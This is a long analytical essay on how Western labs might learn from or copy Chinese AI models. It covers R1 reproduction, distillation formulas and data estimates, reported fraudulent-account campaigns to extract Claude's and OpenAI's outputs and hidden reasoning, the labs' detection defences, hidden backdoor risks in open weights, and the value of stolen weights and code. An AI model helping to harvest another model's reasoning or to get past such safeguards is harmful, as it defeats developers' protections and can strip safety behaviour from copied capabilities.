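This produced R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its output was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this by training the model on a few thousand tidied-up examples, then with more reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 filtered examples, and finally with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded general helpfulness. The first step lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later ones raised it to 79.8%. The score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3% over the four steps.

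Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper gave the training cost, $294,000, for the first time. That was on top of about $6 million for the base model. According to the supplement, the reinforcement-learning questions included 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 on general subjects. The supplement also includes some of the prompts that DeepSeek used to generate and check examples. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quoted a comment that the company had "basically showed its hand" by going through peer review, but DeepSeek released only samples of the data.

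### What others reproduced

People outside China reproduced the central idea within days, on a very small scale. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues used the same kind of reward to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on a number puzzle. The model learned to check its own attempts, and the training cost less than $30.

Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models, set out to rebuild all of R1. Its Open-R1 project began in late January 2025 and had three planned steps. The first was to match the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The second was to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, for which Hugging Face would need its own large set of questions. The third was to go all the way from a base model to a finished one. In late May, Hugging Face announced that it had completed the first step, with 350,000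 checked answers from R1 and a model of 7 billion weights that matched DeepSeek's model of the same size. The other two steps, which were the hard ones, were still unfinished.

The method spread quickly, and by October 2025 it was common enough that Barbero and colleagues used a variant of it to train a Qwen model as the starting point for their own experiment. But Hugging Face's Open-R1 project had not rebuilt R1 at full size when it finished its first step. Guo and colleagues say the method depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, none of which come with the weights. Their paper was more useful than the weights to anyone trying the reinforcement learning, because nobody could have worked out the reward rule from R1's 671 billion parameters. Open-R1's first step, by contrast, needed only R1's answers.

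R1 is weaker evidence about the case that worries Stokes, because OpenAI already had reasoning models when DeepSeek released R1. Nobody has yet had to reproduce, with only the weights and no paper, a Chinese technique that no Western lab had.

### American products built on Chinese weights

American companies can build a business on a Chinese model without understanding how it was made. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 that it said performed comparably to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had started from one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* identifies the model as Kimi K2.5 and says that SpaceX completed its purchase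 of Cursor in August, at an implied value of $60 billion.

Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap". The delivery company DoorDash approved several families of Chinese models for its own systems. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies running the models on their own machines, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of American business.

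On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into Chinese AI models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban these models from federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token and that no American open-weight model competed on price and performance. They therefore proposed a national programme to build one, with public computing power and "lawful access" to the best American models for training. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

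Uren finds the security argument vague. The report warns of growing risks that ordinary tests might miss, which is true of any AI system. Running the weights on an American server keeps customers' data out of China. But the developer could still have trained the model to behave badly in some rare situation. DoorDash checks each model file against a cryptographic fingerprint, which shows that nobody has altered it since the developer published it, but neither this check nor reading the weights would reveal such training.

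The three companies chose these models for price and flexibility. Cursor started from Kimi, so it could focus on making the model better at programming.

### If the best models stay closed

Learning from Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them, and Alibaba has already stopped publishing its best ones. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model without open weights. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba released three more closed models in three days. Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, with 2.4 trillion weights, of which it uses 71 billion for each token. TecAdmin found no published weights, technical report or model card for it. Alibaba promised only that smaller open-weight versions would come soon.

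Money is the main reason Chinese labs are keeping some models closed. Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and it earns less of that from models that anyone can run elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argues that smaller Chinese labs are under even more pressure because they have raised so little from investors. By its count, Gulf investors have put about $100 million into the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu has announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. Safety may become another reason. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links new security measures in Qwen4-Max to incidents that raised concern about hackers using open-weight models.

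The trend isn't uniform. Moonshot published Kimi K3 three months after ChinaTalk's article, along with more of its training software than most companies release. A developer with little computing power of its own benefits when other companies run its model. But K3 came with a licence, and Moonshot could tighten the terms for its next release.

If the others followed Alibaba, Western users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would quickly fall behind. K3 was about 5 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's scale when it came out. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, K3 will be 19 points behind by July 2027. Fine-tuning could close some of that gap on particular tasks. If smaller Qwen4 models share the flagship's design, outsiders could also use them to examine changes that Alibaba has so far described only in general terms.

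Startups that build on free weights would lose the most. The big American labs would lose less for now, because they have models at least as good. In Alibaba's own launch charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one programming benchmark, compared with 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Western labs may have less to learn from if a Chinese company pulls ahead. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal. That makes it the developer most openly trying to build what Stokes fears, and it keeps its best work private. Customers can still buy access to Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's data-centre regions in Singapore and Virginia, but a Western lab trying to copy the model would have to work from its answers.

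## Copying a model by training on its answers

A customer of a closed model gets only its answers, but those answers make good training data. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers regularly distill their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers tools that let its customers do it too. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models without permission, and those accusations are the largest body of evidence on how well the method works. A Western lab that wanted to copy a closed Chinese model would have to use much the same method.

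### Probabilities and written answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method in 2015. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

loss = −sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)]

Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be", and the teacher gives 60% to "sunny", 30% to "cloudy" and 10% to "wet". A student that gives them 40%, 40% and 20% has a loss of 0.99. The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns from this one position that "cloudy" was a reasonable choice and "wet" a poor one.

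Most distillation today uses only text. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them:

loss = −ln(student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

This is the formula for ordinary training, with the teacher's writing in place of text from the internet. If the teacher writes "sunny", the student's loss is 0.92 and training makes "sunny" more likely, but that answer doesn't show that "cloudy" would also have been acceptable. The developer would need about 100 answers to the same prompt to estimate the teacher's 10% probability for "wet" to within about 3 percentage points.

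Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a closed model can't use the first method because the seller doesn't show them the probabilities it needs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate all of these probabilities. The method therefore works on Kimi K3 but not on Claude, though it's awkward when the model being copied and the model being trained split text into different tokens.

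Many American developers also hide their models' written reasoning. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls these transcripts the most valuable data for a distiller. Each token the teacher writes gives the student one correction, so the student learns very little from a one-line answer to a hard problem and much more from 3,000 tokens of working that show how to reach the answer.

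### What a student can learn

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses for a teacher model: producing new training material, writing out the reasoning behind an answer, removing errors from existing data, and grading the student's work during reinforcement learning. Harder tasks need a stronger teacher to grade them. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a strong one can judge whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking it.

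Some Chinese researchers have openly described using the output of OpenAI's models to train other models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

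Distillation works best on skills that the answers show in full, such as the steps of a proof or the commands that fix a bug. Lambert thinks a lab can get a massive boost from a little of the best model's data in an area where it hasn't yet built its own training. Hugging Face's small copy of DeepSeek's work learned to reason from 350,000 of R1's answers. General knowledge probably transfers less well, because the student model learns only the facts that appear in the answers. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a good teacher model's answers make a student worse, and says that finding out why is a research problem.

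A student doesn't necessarily take on its teacher's other habits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open-weight models on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a set of 76 pairs of questions, the DeepSeek model was 45 points more censored on subjects sensitive in China than on matched controls. The students got better at financial reasoning and were no more censored than before. All three researchers work for CTGT, which sells AI to financial firms and has an interest in showing that such models are safe to use. American developers warn that a student can likewise pick up Claude's or GPT's hacking skills without the safeguards that stop the original from helping criminals.

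### Why the student still needs compute

The student must already be a capable model. Nobody has used distillation to replace the first stage of training, in which a model is trained on trillions of tokens, and a company that skipped that stage would have nothing worth refining. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and partly on the compute available to train it.

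Imitation also works less well on long tasks. If a student has a 1% chance of straying from the teacher's path at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without straying. Once it strays, the teacher's transcripts may not show how to recover. Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the student on its own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

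A good teacher model can make that stage much more productive. If a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 tries, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. When every attempt fails, the method DeepSeek used for R1 has nothing to reward. If learning from a teacher's solutions first raises the student's success rate to one in ten, the chance of at least one success rises to 81%. CNAS describes the two kinds of training as reinforcing each other in this way.

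Distillation also saves compute. The teacher's owner runs the chips that generate the answers, so a lab that can't buy enough chips can effectively use someone else's. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Lambert says American academics do this too, and that getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

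### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's answers without permission. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of training on those answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges, each a request and a reply, to DeepSeek, mostly about reasoning and grading. It attributes 3.4 million to Moonshot, on coding, data analysis and tool use, and 13 million to MiniMax, mainly on coding agents, which are models that do programming work by themselves.

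Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

Alibaba's campaign was much larger. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators linked to the company had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September the reported count had risen to 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly three million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese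 AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. The first figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million.

Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese labs and alleged that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of those conversations contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state bodies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

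All of these counts come from companies that compete with the accused and want tighter rules on China. They are also minimums, because Anthropic can count only what it detects.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

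Chinese officials don't accept that distillation is theft. When American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where someone had stolen intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories but contain no instruction to distil American models. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Anthropic's June accusation, and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a later one. China's commerce ministry accused American firms of having "extensively distilled Chinese models".

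### How much data the campaigns produced

The number of tokens in an exchange isn't public. A short answer might have 2,000, while Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 for the coding work in the February campaigns. The table uses 2,000 and 25,000 and compares the results with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V3.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of V3's first stage | Tokens at 25,000 each | Share of V3's first stage |
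|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 3.8 billion | 0.03% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% | 85 billion | 0.6% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% | 325 billion | 2.2% |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.4% | 720 billion | 4.9% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 2.0% | 3.8 trillion | 26% |

The low assumption is probably too low for reasoning and coding. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples totalling 6.4 billion tokens. With about 800,000 examples, that is an average of about 8,000 tokens each. Anthropic has also said that its defences blocked trillions of tokens from malicious networks, though some of that traffic may have been unrelated to distillation.

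Even 0.4% is a lot for the later stages of training, which use far less data than the first. Developers also choose that data much more carefully. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's first 28.8 million exchanges would total nine times R1's fine-tuning set and nearly three times the 20 billion tokens the Allen Institute used to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. Lambert says ten times as much data as Olmo 3 had would be very reasonable.

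But some of these answers wouldn't have been good enough to use, and some were grades or rewritten data that never went into a training set as text. CNAS argues that the tokens taken by the first three companies, divided among them, would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". Divided equally, Lambert's total of 150 to 400 billion gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is eight to 21 times R1's set. But DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges, which would come to only 3.8 billion tokens even at 25,000 each. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

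### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese strategy

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much it improved their models. CNAS makes the inference more carefully, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market to put so much into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It adds that China has few suppliers of expert-written training data and practice tasks, so its labs may depend on American models for both. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

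CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in software and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding skill is easy to distil or because Chinese companies care more about software, since it sells. SCSP, another Washington think tank, wants stronger action against distillation, but it makes the general point in its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, that "Convergence does not establish causation".

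The strongest version of the agencies' claim is hard to believe because of the dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they don't make that clear in the advisory, and the early versions are the ones that made DeepSeek famous. OpenAI made an older accusation about R1, that DeepSeek had gained access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

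The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, while the final training run of DeepSeek's much smaller V3 took about eight weeks. So Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, though those stages matter a great deal for coding. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

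The timing is little help in Alibaba's case either. Its largest campaign overlapped with the months when Chinese models closed part of the gap, but Qwen3.7-Max, which accounted for some of that progress, came out in May. According to Anthropic's June count, the campaign had begun less than six weeks before the end of that month.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their view fits the published record better. Answers from Claude can't have taught Moonshot how to build a model with 896 experts or DeepSeek how to train one cheaply, though they could have taught both companies' models to work like a good programming agent, the skill the campaigns concentrated on. In February, Lambert thought distillation wasn't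 a crucial factor, but Anthropic hadn't yet reported Alibaba's far larger campaigns.

Distillation has probably become an important source of data for the later stages of training, and some Chinese labs would probably fall further behind without it. One source on the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 partly blamed American defences, which supports this view. But the evidence is not strong enough to call distillation "core".

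### Western labs as students

American developers train on Chinese models' answers too. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. It did not need fake accounts, because K2.5 is an open-weight model. SCSP says the key distinction is authorisation, and by that test the two countries' conduct differs, though this does not settle whether either kind is lawful.

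The ministry's word "extensively" is hard to check because a lab that runs Kimi or Qwen on its own machines leaves the Chinese developer no record of its requests. Anthropic could count Alibaba's requests because they went through Anthropic's systems.

For a Western lab, an open Chinese model is in some ways a better teacher than a closed American one, because the lab can see its full reasoning, use the probability method, and pay only for the chips. But the lab may not need a Chinese teacher. When Yu and colleagues trained an American model on its own answers, it scored the same in financial reasoning as the one trained on answers from the stronger Chinese model. CTGT's version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.6% on that test, slightly above Kimi K3's 81.9%, and cost 160 times less per query. If this holds for other specialised work, much of the benefit comes from practising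 on good examples of one task, and a better teacher adds little.

Training on a Chinese model's answers would matter more for a task that no Western model could do, because the Chinese model would then be a Western lab's only source of good examples.

### Copying a closed Chinese model

The answers would be cheap if a Chinese company sold access. The low estimate for Alibaba's first campaign against Claude is 58 billion tokens. At Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max, $4.50 per million tokens, that many would cost about $260,000, a little less than DeepSeek spent on the later stages of R1's training. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the same number of exchanges would cost $3.2 million. A frontier lab could easily afford either sum. American labs would also get better results from this kind of training than Chinese labs do, since they would start with stronger models and have far more chips for reinforcement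 learning.

The Chinese company could defend itself, though, with measures like Anthropic's. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to customers only in encrypted form. According to its *Preserved thinking*, on several of its newest models only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can reuse it. Anthropic also runs a two-stage automatic check for attempts to extract reasoning, bans or limits persistent offenders, and charges them for the requests it blocks. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The company says in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

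OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger improvement. In the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has new safeguards. Both companies are testing against attacks they know about, so a distiller with a new method might do better.

These defences mostly protect the reasoning, and a paying customer still gets the answers. If Alibaba had taken 99% less between May and July, it would still have had the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 3 billion tokens, nearly half the size of R1's fine-tuning set. When a model works as an agent, the customer normally sees its final reply, a summary of its reasoning and its use of tools. A student model can learn a good deal from those, because the files the teacher edited and the tests it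 ran show most of how it did the job.

The seller could also make the answers unreliable. The American agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. A Western lab would have to check the answers it bought, which is easy for code, since it can be run, but hard for a legal memo.

Distillation could therefore work against a better Chinese model that was publicly sold, especially in coding and mathematics, where a lab can check each answer automatically. A few thousand verified solutions to problems that the Western model almost never solves might be enough to get reinforcement learning started. The lab would gain some of the Chinese model's skills, some months late, but not its training recipe. If the Chinese model was better because of a new training method, the lab couldn't learn that method from the answers and would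 have to distil again each time China released something better. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned Chinese developers in 2024 about depending on distillation in this way.

Robot models are harder to copy this way because the student model needs both video of the robot at work and the matching joint positions. Anyone can film the robot, but its maker may not let the owner record the joint positions.

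All of this assumes that China would let foreigners use the system. Anthropic already keeps Claude out of China, and in April 2026 it gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its capabilities. A Chinese company with AGI, or the government behind it, would have at least as much reason to keep foreigners out. Lambert expects that if distillation becomes an extreme risk, developers will stop selling direct access to their models and offer them only inside their own products. Without access, a rival would have no answers to train on and could copy the model only by stealing its files from the owner's computers.

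## What stolen weights and code would be worth

Suppose a Chinese company has a closed model that is clearly better than any Western one, and an American spy service gets hold of some of the company's files. The weights would be a finished product, while the code, data and notes would help a lab build its own model. The table gives the rough value of each to a leading American lab with plenty of chips and experienced staff.

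| What the spies take | What the lab could do with it | How long it would stay useful | What the lab would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, test and adapt the model, and train other models on its answers | Until Western models catch up, probably months | The recipe for the next version |
| Training code | See the exact design and settings, and reuse parts | About one generation of models, longer for the best ideas in it | The data, and the reasons for each choice |
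| Training data | Train its own models on the examples and graded tasks | Until new models find the tasks too easy | A way of making harder ones |
| Research notes | Use the methods that worked and skip the ones that failed | Anything from weeks to years | Practice in applying them |
| Internal records | Learn how capable the model is and what the company plans | Weeks or months | Anything to build with |

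### What the weights would add

A thief with the weights can use the model straight away, without doing any research (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, 2026). This saves more time than money. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, puts the largest training runs of 2024 at up to $400 million. The big American labs can afford that, but spending more wouldn't spare them the months their own models would need to catch up.

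Suppose the Chinese model is 6 points ahead on Epoch AI's scale, roughly the lead that American models have had over the best Chinese ones this year. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, American models would reach its level in about five months without the theft. If stealing the weights and checking them took four months, the theft would save about one month. If the lead were 20 points, it would save more than a year.

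While the lead lasted, the lab could use the stolen model to train its own models, with access to all the probabilities and written reasoning that the owner would hide from customers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* raises the concern that China will do this with American models, moving their abilities into smaller and cheaper ones. An American lab could do the same, and its models would keep the skills they had learned after the stolen model became outdated.

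Weights would also be worth more to an American thief than to a Chinese one, because the American would have more chips to run them on. If the United States had 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, as in the projection Anthropic cites, American companies could run about 11 copies for every one that China could. If Stokes is right that AGI is valuable only when it is used, the United States might benefit more from a copied Chinese AGI than China would.

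### What the code, data and notes would add

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. They note that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. This gives a rough way of valuing a lead in methods:

value of the lead, as a multiple of computing power = 2^(lead in months ÷ 8)

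A lab that stole methods five months ahead of its own would get about 1.5 times as much out of its chips. With methods a year ahead, it would get 2.8 times as much. To get 10 times as much, it would need methods about 27 months ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that stealing America's AI secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese labs have stayed within months of them. The secrets may have leaked, as he warned, or Chinese researchers may have worked things out for themselves. If Chinese labs took the lead, it would probably also be by months, so stealing their secrets would probably be worth closer to a 1.5-fold increase in computing power than a tenfold one. That would still be a large gain for a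 company with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The formula gives an average, and a single idea can be worth much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have greatly improved every language model they trained afterwards. Other ideas are hard to keep secret for long. RAND's researchers cite reasoning models as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and work out, as DeepSeek did with R1.

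Training code would reveal details that published papers leave vague, such as the exact settings and the order of the steps. But an American lab probably couldn't just run it, because a company writes its code for its own machines. If those machines used Huawei chips, engineers would have to rewrite much of the code for Nvidia chips.

Most of the text from the first stage of training would be of little use to American labs, which have already collected their own. The examples and graded tasks from the later stages would be worth more. Some of them might be answers from Claude or GPT, so an American company could end up with its own model's output.

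In robotics, data might be the best thing to steal, because it is scarce. If 20,000 hours of demonstrations were filmed by three cameras at about 1 GB an hour each, the files would total 60 TB, roughly as much as the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The data would be most useful to a lab with similar robots.

Research notes might gain value fastest. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Stolen blueprints aren't enough to build one and keep it running, because that takes decades of engineers' experience. But companies now write down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and a thief can copy those notes. Lohn doesn't estimate how much know-how this covers, and some instructions written for one company's tools won't make sense elsewhere. Still, an American lab could have its own agents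 read thousands of pages of Chinese notes, which would once have taken a team of translators and engineers.

Internal records would help a government more than a lab, because they could show whether China really had AGI. CNAS separately recommends better tracking of when AI systems pass important thresholds. Lohn makes a similar point about China, which can't try Anthropic's Mythos and so has to steal the model to find out what it can do. A company's test results might answer that question without anyone taking the model.

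### Whether weights or methods matter more

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought protecting the methods was more urgent than protecting the weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods, he wrote, "doesn't do that much" for China. He expected this to change once a model could do the work of an AI researcher. He worried most about the theft of such a model, because the thief could use copies of it to invent the next one without the original methods.

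In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also treat a lab close to fully automating AI research as the main case for the strongest protection. They expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the lab, more than from sales to customers. So the best model to steal might be one its owner has never released.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. That limits what American secrets are worth to Chinese labs, which are short of chips. The big American labs have all three, so Chinese secrets could be worth more to them than American secrets are to Chinese labs.

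Until models can do most AI research themselves, good notes and code would probably help an American lab more than weights that go out of date in months. If China had AGI, its weights would be worth more than the notes and code. Even then, the lab would need chips both to run copies of the automated researcher and to run their experiments, so it couldn't turn the theft into a better model immediately.

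### Thefts and leaks so far

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files over about a year, covering the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Ding then founded a company in China, which claimed in its pitch to have experience with Google's platform and to "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

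A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, although Mahmood had written in April that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison.

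The case shows that one employee can take a great deal, but not that the files helped anyone. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. A spy service would presumably be better organised, but it would still need someone who could build with what it took.

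Chinese companies have been careless too. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, the security firm Wiz found one of the company's databases open to anyone on the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek quickly closed it after Wiz reported it. Wiz didn't report finding weights or training code, but it deliberately avoided looking further, so it couldn't say what else an attacker might have reached. Because DeepSeek was already giving its best weights away, a similar lapse at a company with a closed model would matter much more.

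The clearest evidence that American spies could get into a Chinese technology company is more than a decade old. In March 2014, *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) reported that the National Security Agency had entered the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, based on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. *NSA Hacks Huawei* (Schneier, 2014) summarised the reports as saying that the agency had copied the source code of Huawei's products and most of the company's e-mail.

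The agency was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and for ways to spy on other countries through Huawei's equipment. The documents didn't describe a plan to help American firms build better routers, and the US government denied doing so. The operation is therefore good evidence that the agency could get into Huawei's systems, but weak evidence on whether a Western company could use what was taken.

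Some people think China has already taken far more from American labs. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report in which the firm Gladstone AI concluded that Chinese intelligence probably had access to important American secrets, including weights. The investor Marc Andreessen has said he assumes China downloads American labs' research and code every night.

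Alibaba's behaviour is a reason to doubt the strongest versions of this claim. Anyone with Claude's weights could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, with the full reasoning, so Alibaba would have had little reason to distil Claude on the scale that Anthropic alleges. Chinese intelligence might have the weights and not share them, or Alibaba might not have enough chips to run the model on that scale, but the simpler explanation is that Alibaba didn't have the weights.

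### How well the labs protect their files

In 2024, RAND published the scale that most people use to rate labs' security. Its report identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a lab and defined five levels of protection, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND's 2026 report adapted the scale to research know-how, and the right-hand column lists some of the measures it added.

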